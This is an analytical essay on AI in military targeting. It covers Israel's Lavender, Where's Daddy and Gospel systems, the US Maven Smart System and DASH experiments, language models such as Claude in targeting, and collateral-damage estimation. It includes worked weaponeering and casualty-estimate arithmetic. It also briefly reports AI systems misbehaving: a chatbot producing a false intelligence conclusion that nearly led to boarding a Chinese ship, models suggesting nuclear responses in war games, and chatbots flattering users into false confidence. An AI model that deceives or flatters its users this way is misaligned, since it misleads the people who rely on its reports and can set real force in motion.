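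Some of the officers defended this approach. One said that in war there is no time to build a full case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept the software's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right, since grief and anger can distort judgement. Testing this would require comparing Lavender's errors with those of analysts under the same pressure, and no such comparison is public.

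It is unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted, because the officers' accounts conflict. One said it lasted only a week or two. But the sweeping approval reportedly came after about two weeks, and another officer said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks after that. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates.

### What the 10 per cent error rate means

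Sceptics and supporters of Lavender both cite its error rate of 10 per cent. This is the share of sampled names on the list that the checkers judged to be wrong, not the share of all civilians that Lavender flagged. In the invented territory, if the list had 30,000 names and 3,000 were wrong, the software would have flagged only 0.6 per cent of non-members. Flagging 10 per cent of them would add 47,000 wrong names.

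A 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed wrongly, assuming the sample came from a list with the same threshold. If the army lowered the threshold after the check to reach 37,000, the error rate was probably higher.

Lavender's reported accuracy also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to +972 Magazine, they tested whether the system had identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but the magazine then treats the other 10 per cent as people who were not in the military wing, which is a different test. Hamas also governed Gaza, so if the checkers accepted civil servants as affiliated, they counted civilians as correct results, and the share of people whom the army could not lawfully attack may have been well above 10 per cent.

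The staff checked the army's list against the army's own files, where an old mistake about a person could have misled both them and the software. This is a bigger problem than the sample size, since with 400 names chance would typically shift the result by no more than about three percentage points either way. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that no outsider has audited the figure.

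### The army's reply

+972 Magazine shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. In its April 2024 reply to the newspaper, the IDF said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

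The army gave more detail in a June 2024 statement and held the same position when it last updated the statement in October 2026. Under its rules, an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules also forbid relying solely on a person's inclusion in Lavender.

The army's denial that it tries to predict membership is hard to reconcile with Col. Yoav's lecture. +972 Magazine does not quote him using the name Lavender, so the army could say he was describing another tool. But the scoring he described is the same kind of prediction the army denies making.

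On the question of review, the army mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if staff broke the rules or commanders relaxed them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Logs showing how many names analysts rejected, and how long they took, would help settle the matter.

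### The Washington Post's account

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Three of the people confirmed that Lavender scored individuals on how likely they were to be members, and said it was developed in 2020. They listed some of the same scoring features as Sariel's book, as well as being mentioned in Hamas files. This is the best corroboration of +972 Magazine's account, but most of the evidence again comes from anonymous sources, and readers can't tell whether the two outlets shared any of them.

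The newspaper gives a wider range for the time spent checking, reporting that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, the system for rating buildings and other objects. Two people said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

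The 20-second review probably happened, but it was not the only practice. In the invented territory, using one independent report instead of two raises the share of wrong names on the longer list from about 1 to 10 per cent, and using none raises it to 47 per cent.

A shortage of staff does not fully explain why the check was so short. According to the Washington Post, about 300 soldiers worked in the army's target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, together they could have checked 37,000 names in less than a day at three minutes each, in about eight days at half an hour each, or in eleven weeks at five hours each. These estimates are rough, because the soldiers had other targets to vet and finding new evidence takes longer than reading a file.

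The newspaper also reports that an analyst could view the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or a human source. A commander could therefore approve a target without knowing that the main evidence for it was a software-generated score.

### Where's Daddy and the family home

Locating people is a separate step from giving them a membership score. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army linked people to family homes and used several programs to track thousands of them at once. One program, Where's Daddy, alerted a targeting officer when a suspect entered his home, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. Any error in Lavender's list carried over to the tracking list, and tracking could add errors about who was in the house.

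Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect he thought it was a serious decision. His decision had the same effect as lowering a threshold, though he ranked far below the commander who approved the strikes.

The evidence for Where's Daddy is testimony. The IDF rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes" in its reply to the Guardian, but it did not address the tracking program by name there or in its longer statement. A soldier told the Washington Post about another method, in which the army obtained live photographs of people in their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members. His account supports the claim that the army looked for suspects at home, but it does not confirm every detail about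 Where's Daddy.

### The Gospel and the rating of buildings

The Gospel, or Habsora, suggests physical objects as targets instead of people. The Washington Post describes it as an umbrella system that draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One of them searched satellite images for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former officer said such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. The fabric search is close to ordinary object recognition, and an analyst can look at the fabric in the image.

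A flat is hard to judge as a target because it is a military objective only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for military purposes. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes claims that the Gospel, an Israeli targeting system, combines drone footage, intercepted messages and data on people's movements to locate militants. If the system marks a building because a suspected militant goes there, any mistake about him carries over to the building, and the same phone record may be counted twice, as evidence about him and about the building.

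The army confirms that the Gospel exists and says that it only suggests which objects an analyst should research. In November 2023, the army acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a text in the AI Incident Database. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 conflict. His figures measure only output, and the increase could have come from finding more real rocket pits or from accepting weaker evidence. The number of suggestions that analysts rejected is not public.

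### Reporting from 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has covered the technology's scale more than its accuracy. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October 2023 attack. This increase does not show that the products were used to rate anyone as a target.

Woodcock cites a figure from the arms maker Elbit Systems of 850,000 targets that systems detected in real time by the end of 2025. She takes such numbers to suggest that the army had targeted about half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. This conclusion doesn't follow, because she gives the figure in a discussion of Gaza and Lebanon together, systems can detect the same person or vehicle many times, and a detection is not a decision to attack. The figure is also not an updated count of the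 37,000 names from Lavender.

In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA* presented new testimony from Israeli soldiers. Its directors, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers (Danan, *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation*, 2026). The army objected that it could not verify the witnesses' identities and roles (The Jerusalem Post, *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims*). Abraham replied that the filmmakers had verified both the identities and the cases, and that Guardian editors had access to the raw material (The Times of Israel, *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths*, 2026).

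The film adds witnesses, but it is not an independent test of the earlier reporting, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine. The army says intelligence staff often saw only the early stages of planning, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). The film-makers answer that their sources included people who took part in final approvals, and that they checked testimony against classified documents, which the public can't see.

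### Three people a score can misjudge

One of +972 Magazine's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Civil defence workers in Gaza were employed by the Hamas-run government and may have called the same offices and shared the same chat groups as Hamas fighters. If the source is right, the software learned to look for people like them. More computing power or a higher threshold would not correct a civil defence worker's high score, because the software would be accurately reproducing a wrong label. Someone would have to decide which jobs make a person a member and then change the training examples. An individual worker might also be a fighter, but only evidence about what he does could show that.

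When a phone changes hands, analysts may give the new user the previous user's score. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, for example, the number keeps its history of suspicious contacts, so the brother gets the fighter's score. B. said that this happened often and caused most of Lavender's mistakes. Analysts would not detect the swap by listening for a male voice, but they might by comparing faces.

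Even if the phone still belongs to the right man, he may not be with it. A soldier in *NAZA* describes the bombing of a flat after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. His two young daughters were at home, and the soldier says both died. Better evidence that the father was a member would not have prevented this, because the mistake was about where he was.

Facial recognition could make matters worse for a man who left the group three years ago, because correctly matching him to an old photograph in the files would look like confirmation that he is still a member. According to the Washington Post, some soldiers worried that the matches seemed accurate but nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members. The files keep records of joining and serving but may have no record of a member leaving. If a man has been silent for a long time, he may have left, he may be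 hiding, or the army may have lost track of his phone. An analyst needs recent evidence of what he does to tell which is true, and the software can't supply that by recalculating a score from old files.

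## How a proposed target becomes an order

Once an analyst has accepted a target, it competes with every other accepted target for the available aircraft and weapons. Software can rank the targets by what the commander wants to achieve, match them with weapons and lay out a plan of attack. After an officer approves the plan, the software can fill in the message that orders a unit to carry it out. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, this is ten times what was possible before MSS. Nobody can weigh 1,000 targets against each other in a day, so at that pace the plan depends heavily on the numbers people gave the software beforehand.

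### Ranking targets against the commander's objectives

To rank a rocket launcher against a bridge, software needs a number for how much destroying each would help the commander. Suppose the commander wants to stop rocket fire on a port and keep enemy reinforcements from crossing a river. The staff give both objectives a weight of 2. They judge that destroying the launcher contributes 5 points to the first objective only, and destroying the bridge contributes 3 points to the second only. The launcher is then worth 2 × 5 = 10 and the bridge 2 × 3 = 6. If the commander later decides that stopping the reinforcements matters half as much, its weight falls to 1 and the bridge's value falls to 3.

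Some methods also rank targets by numbers that change with the situation. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which deals with assigning interceptors, gives each target a basic priority and a second number for its current relevance, such as how close it is to something worth defending or how soon it will hit. The ranking can therefore change from minute to minute without anyone adjusting the weights.

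The 5 and the 3 are judgements about cause and effect in a war, and they can be wrong even when everyone agrees on them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who sees "operational excellence" in the use of systems like Maven but no causal mechanism linking the targets to the war's aims. Better ranking software would not supply that link, because it takes the contributions as given.

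### The weapon-assignment problem

The next step is to match targets with weapons. In the textbook version, the planner knows the value of each target and the probability that each weapon destroys it. Under any plan, each target keeps some chance of surviving. The software multiplies that chance by the target's value, adds up the results for all targets and looks for the plan with the lowest total:

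minimise Σ (value of target × probability that the target survives)

Suppose the launcher has a value of 10, the bridge has a value of 6, and two weapons are available. Weapon A, a large guided bomb, destroys the launcher with probability 0.8 and the bridge with probability 0.7. Weapon B, a small armed drone, destroys the launcher with probability 0.6 but the bridge with probability only 0.2. If A goes to the bridge and B to the launcher, the expected value left standing is 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. The reverse leaves 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. The first assignment is better because it leaves less value standing. A goes to the bridge, even though it is the better weapon against the launcher, because B is unlikely to destroy the bridge.

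| Plan | Value left if the bridge is worth 6 | Value left if the bridge is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A to the bridge, B to the launcher | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| A to the launcher, B to the bridge | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Both to the launcher | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Both to the bridge | 11.4 | 10.7 |

If the bridge is valued at 3, the best plan sends both weapons to the launcher. The launcher then survives with a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the total expected value of the surviving targets is 0.8 + 3 = 3.8.

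The system recommends a different plan if the value of the bridge falls below about 4.6. Nobody can determine from intelligence reports whether a bridge is worth 4 or 5 on a scale that the staff invented. An officer who sees only the winning plan can't tell that it depends on this value, and may spend a long time checking the weapons without checking the values. In that case, whoever set the values has shaped the recommendation more than the officer who approves it. It would help if the screen also showed the second-best plan and how much a value would have to change for that plan to rank first.

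The ranking of the plans also depends on the probabilities. If weapon A's chance against the bridge were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the winning plan in the first column would leave 7.0, and two of the other plans would be better.

Real versions of the problem also count what the weapons cost. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) minimises the sum of the surviving value and the cost of the weapons. Suppose the bridge is worth 3 and each weapon costs 1.5 on the same scale. Using both weapons against the launcher now scores 3.8 + 3 = 6.8, while sending only the bomb scores 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5, so the software would keep the drone in reserve. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) also describes a way to treat surviving value and weapon cost separately and find the plans that can't reduce one without increasing the other. A person can then see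 the trade-off and has to choose among those plans.

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.4 is correct only if the two weapons miss independently of each other. A second weapon protects against a faulty fuze in the first, but if both use the same wrong coordinates from a faulty database, both miss, and the launcher's chance of survival is far higher than 0.08.

Large problems force further shortcuts. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ ways to give each weapon a target, too many to try. According to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, practical versions score each pair of weapon and target separately. That makes the problem easy to solve, but it can miss that a second weapon on the same target adds less than the first. If software gave each weapon the target with the highest value times probability for that weapon, both would go to the launcher (8 against 4.2 for the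 bomb, 6 against 1.2 for the drone). The expected surviving target value would then be 6.8, including 6 for the bridge, instead of 5.8.

The formula does not include harm to civilians unless someone adds a term for it. Without that term, assigning two weapons instead of one to a launcher beside a farmhouse improves the score even if people live in the farmhouse.

### What Maven recommends

The AI Asset Tasking Recommender in MSS proposes which platforms and munitions to use against each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder, citing a Guardian report, adds that the system also takes into account stock levels and how a weapon has performed against similar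 targets.

These factors need weights too. If time to strike counts most, the nearest aircraft will top the list even if it carries a heavier bomb than the target needs. The ranking has then put speed ahead of the suitability of the weapon before the officer sees it. The officer can still choose a lower-ranked option if there is time to find out why it was ranked lower.

During a demonstration that DefenseScoop reported, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the clicks that produce a detection as "left click, right click, left click". He says users can now identify a target, develop a course of action and carry it out in one system. The old transfers between systems wasted time and allowed copying errors, but they may also have put each target in front of more people who could have noticed something odd about it.

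Tom's Hardware attributes a figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour to Vice Admiral Whitworth of the imagery agency NGA. CSIS quotes an assessment, based on exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

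Long-range planning has apparently not kept up as well. Croxton reports that the war with Iran also showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations with a 90-day outlook. Software that quickly pairs one target with one aircraft does not necessarily help a staff decide what to attack next month.

### The point at which a recommendation becomes an order

A recommendation becomes an order when someone with the authority to do so releases the tasking message to a unit. In the planned process that Defense One describes, the plans directorate turns the intelligence staff's target list into a war plan, and the operations staff use that plan to write the tasking orders. Different people therefore propose the target and write the order. In the MSS demonstrations, by contrast, the user who has selected an aircraft can order the strike on the same screen and then watch its effects. The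 command's rules and the software's permissions determine whether that user has the authority to order it.

A tasking message has to state who attacks, when to attack, what and where the target is, and which weapon and fuze to use. By the time an officer approves a plan, most of this is already in the system, so software can copy it into the message. This avoids mistyped coordinates, but the software can also copy an existing error from the target database into the order.

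The information that reaches the officer may also have been produced without human involvement. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, in a template that "no human hands" had worked on. He was talking about intelligence reports, not orders, but if software also drafts the order, the officer who gives approval in between may be the first person to read either.

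Approval also has to apply only to what the officer approved. Suppose an officer approves using a small drone against a launcher because a family lives next door. Ten minutes later the drone is unavailable, and the software replaces it with a guided bomb in the draft order. The expected harm has changed, so the earlier approval shouldn't apply to the new draft, even though the target and time are the same. A system can enforce this by cancelling the approval whenever the weapon, the aim point or the target's position changes. If it updates the draft but keeps the approval, the officer has in effect approved whatever the software chooses later.

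### The DASH experiments

A full course of action pairs weapons with targets and also sets routes, refuelling, timing and the order in which units act. The U.S. Air Force has compared people and software at this kind of work in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in August 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. It brought together serving operators, companies and software developers, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The software took under ten seconds to make its recommendations, and it came up with about 30 times as many options as the teams that worked without it. The development teams had two weeks to build their software (Breaking Defense, 2025), so the results are a poor guide to what a mature product could do.

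Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Pentagon. An officer who spent one minute on each would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output, so in practice software would also have to rank the solutions and choose which few the officer sees. The values in that second ranking would matter as much as those in the first.

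The department described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the department said that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. In a batch of 300 plans, 90 would be unusable at 70 per cent validity, and 30 would still be unusable at 90 per cent.

An American general named Claude was more cautious at a conference a few days after the press release, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He expected the error rate to come down, but said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check that the plans were viable. His example of an error, in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, was a plan with the wrong sensor for the weather. That is harder to notice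 than a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, because the officer has to know both the sensor and the forecast.

The DASH-3 results looked much better for the software. The U.S. Air Force reported that it produced courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, time, force mix and routes, while people took around 19 minutes. The best software reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity", while only 48 per cent of the human options were viable.

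If that 97 per cent holds up outside the experiment, an officer who asks for one plan would be much safer with the software's than with a colleague's. That is a serious argument for using it, and it also explains how the DASH-2 software could be on par with people and still make many errors. But 97 per cent is the best machine's score, so a fair comparison would set it against the best human team's score or use the average machine's score instead. The speed figures also don't fit together well. The Air Force says the machines were "up to 90%" faster, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, not to less than one.

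Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said his team observed no hallucinations (facts invented by a model). Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast to the earlier tests with subtle errors. Both findings can be true, since a plan that contains only true statements can still use the wrong sensor.

A person who has spent 19 minutes on a plan knows which alternatives failed and why, while an officer who receives the plan after 40 seconds has to work that out afterwards or do without it. Researchers would need a separate experiment to test whether this makes the officer worse at noticing when the plan stops fitting the situation. In that experiment, the situation would have to change halfway through in a way the software has no data on.

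### Automated planning in Chinese sources

China's armed forces want similar software. In February 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a review of thousands of procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army, some of them for decision-support systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The requests don't show that the army has a working system, which may be years away.

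Chinese military authors also study Maven closely. On 12 October 2026 the army's news site, 中国军网, published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The U.S. military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). The article credits Maven with grading threats, generating battle plans and choosing strike forces within limits on collateral damage. It relies on foreign press reports for Maven's record in combat, so it doesn't independently confirm any of this.

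The paper's list of weaknesses is more useful. It includes poorer recognition under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, and the risk that in intense fighting the volume of output will overload commanders and make their decisions less efficient. The DASH-2 figure of 300 solutions per problem suggests how that could happen. An opponent who holds this view also has a reason to put out many decoys, since each one adds to the recommendations that American staff have to sort.

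### What language models do in these systems

A language model, which generates text from patterns it learned in training, is useful for the parts of the work that involve text. As with other trained models, an officer cannot check its output by redoing a calculation.

MSS uses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which saw unpublished Palantir documents, describes tools that answer questions about documents a user uploads and search the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies. Other tools let units build their own assistants and help them create new functions without programming. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. An unnamed official told her that the models make targeting five times faster, but no published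 measurement supports this claim.

Language models could also influence the weapon assignment without calculating anything. Suppose a commander writes that stopping the rockets comes first and the bridge matters "if resources allow". Someone has to turn that phrase into a weight. If a language model does it and picks 1 instead of 2, it halves the value of the bridge and changes the best plan, as the table shows, even if every later calculation is correct.

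Reports conflict on what Claude, the language model made by the American company Anthropic, did inside Maven during the war with Iran. The Washington Post, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It attributed this to two people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

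The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One, drawing on Joshi, goes further and says that Claude gives no direct targeting recommendations, but helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and acts as a sophisticated interface. Defense One also argues that Maven doesn't need Claude, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model.

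According to The Decoder, The Guardian wrote that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That description covers the system as a whole and does not establish that Claude performs the evaluation or drafts a legal justification.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The Post's sentence describes Maven with Claude in it, so the detectors could have found the objects, another module could have scored them, and Claude could have delivered the list in reply to a question. The rest of the disagreement is partly about wording. The Americans had already used "points of interest" as a cautious name for the locations they sent to Ukraine. If Claude picks out several hundred points for officers to look at, it affects what they will attack, whatever the list is called. Stored copies of the officers' questions and the system's answers would settle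 most of the disagreement.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In talks over a new contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, one day before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). The armed forces kept using Claude in the war while they waited for a replacement, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in part in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

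Neither restriction appears to rule out the uses described above. A system that ranks targets for an officer who then approves each strike is not a fully autonomous weapon, so the company and the Pentagon could disagree about the contract while Claude helped plan attacks.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring a hostile motive. The court found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to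 reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged it not to (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems, but it is unclear whether Maven still uses it. In a court brief of 15 June, the government cited sworn testimony from Stanley that Maven was already using Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI (reported by Hürriyet Daily News). The brief also credits Maven with helping to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours (quoted by L'Orient Today), but these figures don't show what Grok contributed. The government had a strong incentive to make Grok look important, because it was defending the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit.

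When a planning staff replaces Claude with another model, what officers learned about Claude's typical mistakes may no longer apply, because two models can derive different priorities from the same guidance.

### Language models as military advisers

Early tests of language models as advisers involved decisions made far above a targeting cell. SOFX, a special operations news site, reported that generative models suggested aggressive actions, including nuclear responses, in simulated war games around 2024. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the results don't measure how current systems behave. They do show that an adviser can get every fact right and still lean towards force in the options it offers, an error that fact-checking can't catch.

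According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and follow the model even when they know it is wrong. In February a Princeton paper found that chatbots give users false confidence by tending to agree with them. Neither finding is specific to targeting staff, who have training and a chain of command, but a planner who asks a chatbot whether a plan is sound should not treat its approval as a second opinion.

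A language model's mistake can set military forces in motion, as happened during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report from that spring that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells how an analyst had asked a chatbot about data on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and produced a false conclusion, but the analyst did not notice the error. The analyst then used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command.

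Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, found that its content came from a chatbot and stopped the operation. The account is based on four unnamed sources, who also said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets.

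This account involves no optimiser or tasking recommender. The false sentence reached the commanders in the same format as any other intelligence report, so its appearance gave them no reason to doubt it. If the report had included the relevant lines of the manifest next to its conclusion, the first officer to read it could have compared the two.

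## How weapons effects and civilian casualties are estimated

Weaponeering estimates the chance of destroying a target, which the weapon-assignment formula takes as an input. A collateral damage estimate forecasts civilian harm, which the formula normally leaves out. The officer sees both as figures on a screen, but the chance of destruction comes mostly from weapons tests and statistics, while the forecast of civilian harm also depends on how many people are at home when the bomb lands.

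### The chance of the wanted damage

A weaponeer first needs to know what effect the commander wants on the target. Keeping a rocket launcher from firing for one night takes less damage than destroying it, so the same bomb is more likely to stop it for the night than to destroy it. The weaponeer then works out how close the bomb has to land to have the desired effect and how likely it is to land that close.

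Engineers usually express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the weapons fall. The other half land further away. If the misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance r is:

1 − 0.5^((r ÷ CEP)²)

Suppose a bomb with a CEP of 10 metres must land within 15 metres of the launcher to destroy it. The formula gives the bomb a 79 per cent chance of landing that close.

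Under the same formula, nine in ten of these bombs would land within about 18 metres of the aim point. The American method for estimating civilian harm uses this larger radius, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Anyone comparing accuracy figures from two documents has to check which radius each uses.

The recorded position of the launcher may also be wrong. The method combines this error with the bomb's own by adding their squares and taking the square root. If nine in ten recorded positions lie within 24 metres of the real target, the total error is √(18² + 24²), or 30 metres. The chance of landing within 15 metres of the real launcher then drops from 79 to about 44 per cent, which an officer would not learn by asking only how accurate the bomb is.

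Sharper images might cut the position error from 24 metres to 5. That would reduce the total error to about 19 metres and raise the chance of destroying the launcher to 77 per cent. More accurate coordinates also shrink the area in which civilians are at risk.

### The area at risk

To estimate who might get hurt, an analyst looks up the weapon's "collateral effects radius", which combines the warhead's dangerous range with an allowance for error. If the warhead is dangerous out to 60 metres and the allowance is 30, simple addition gives 90 metres. The analyst draws a circle of that radius around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the result is "low".

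An attack with a low result can still cause harm. In the first three levels of the method, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stand just outside the radius and each has a 5 per cent chance, on average one of them will suffer a serious wound, even though the officer's screen shows the result as low.

The radius also assumes rolling ground and soft soil. The Joint Chiefs warn that on flat, open terrain the danger can reach significantly further than their tables show.

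### The American method, level by level

The method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected places within the weapon's reach?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and does the decision belong to a higher commander?

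Analysts answer these questions in up to five levels, moving to the next level only if the result is "high". They start with a large radius and narrow it at later levels by restricting how the crew may attack. In this invented example, the launcher is 70 metres from a farmhouse and 300 metres from a clinic.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Invented radius | Civilian buildings inside | Result |
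|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | 500 m | Farmhouse and clinic | High |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of one broad type | 250 m | Farmhouse | High |
| 3 | One particular weapon | 90 m | Farmhouse | High |
| 4 | That weapon, exploding below ground | 40 m | None | Low |

The analyst can stop at level 4, but the low result holds only if the crew uses that weapon with that fuze setting. Each further restriction makes the attack less likely to succeed or puts the crew in more danger. The commander therefore has to weigh the risk to civilians against the risk to the mission and the crew.

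The Joint Chiefs call level 1 the most important and complex step. Besides drawing a circle, the analyst confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and must stop if either condition is not met. The analyst also checks whether civilians use the target, whether the attack could release chemicals and whether there are human shields. A target that serves both soldiers and civilians goes to level 5 regardless of what the circle shows.

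The first three levels deal with fragments hitting people in the open. At Level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and that the ground or the target building absorbs the fragments, so he or she assesses blast damage to the surrounding buildings instead. The limit is less than 1 per cent structural damage. The Joint Chiefs admit that nobody has properly measured the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although forces have seen it injure people.

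The 2015 instruction is the most detailed public version, but it is no longer in force. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, which may have different thresholds or procedures. According to the syllabus, analysts qualify in five training days, including 12 hours of practical exercises.

### From floor space to a number of people

If the farmhouse stood 30 metres from the launcher instead of 70, it would be inside the level 4 radius, and the analyst would have to estimate casualties at level 5. The calculation is:

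casualties = floor area × share affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

Suppose the farmhouse has two floors, each 50 by 40 feet, for a total of 4,000 square feet. Half of that area, 2,000 square feet, lies within the radius. A table for the region gives four people per 1,000 square feet in such a house at night, so the analyst expects eight people in the affected part. The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the house lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the house reaches only into the outer half. The farmhouse reaches only into the outer half, so the estimate is 8 × 0.25, or two casualties.

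The factor has no values in between, so if the analyst moves the aim point and one corner of the house crosses into the inner half, the estimate jumps from two to at least eight. The real danger changes little over a metre or so, and an officer who knows about the jump will treat a figure near the boundary with more caution.

Waiting until morning can lower the casualty estimate as much as moving the aim point. If the table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate for an attack at noon with the less favourable aim point is two casualties instead of eight. But the table describes what is normal for that kind of building in that region, and the family in this house may have stopped going out to work when the war began.

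Better information can replace the table. If observers have watched the house for several days and established the "pattern of life", the analyst can use the number of people they saw. The estimate is then valid only as long as the observation is.

The Joint Chiefs designed the procedure to work with or without software. An officer who doubts the result can redo the multiplication on paper, but this does not test the density of four people per 1,000 square feet, which is much harder to check.

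### Casualty limits and who has to approve

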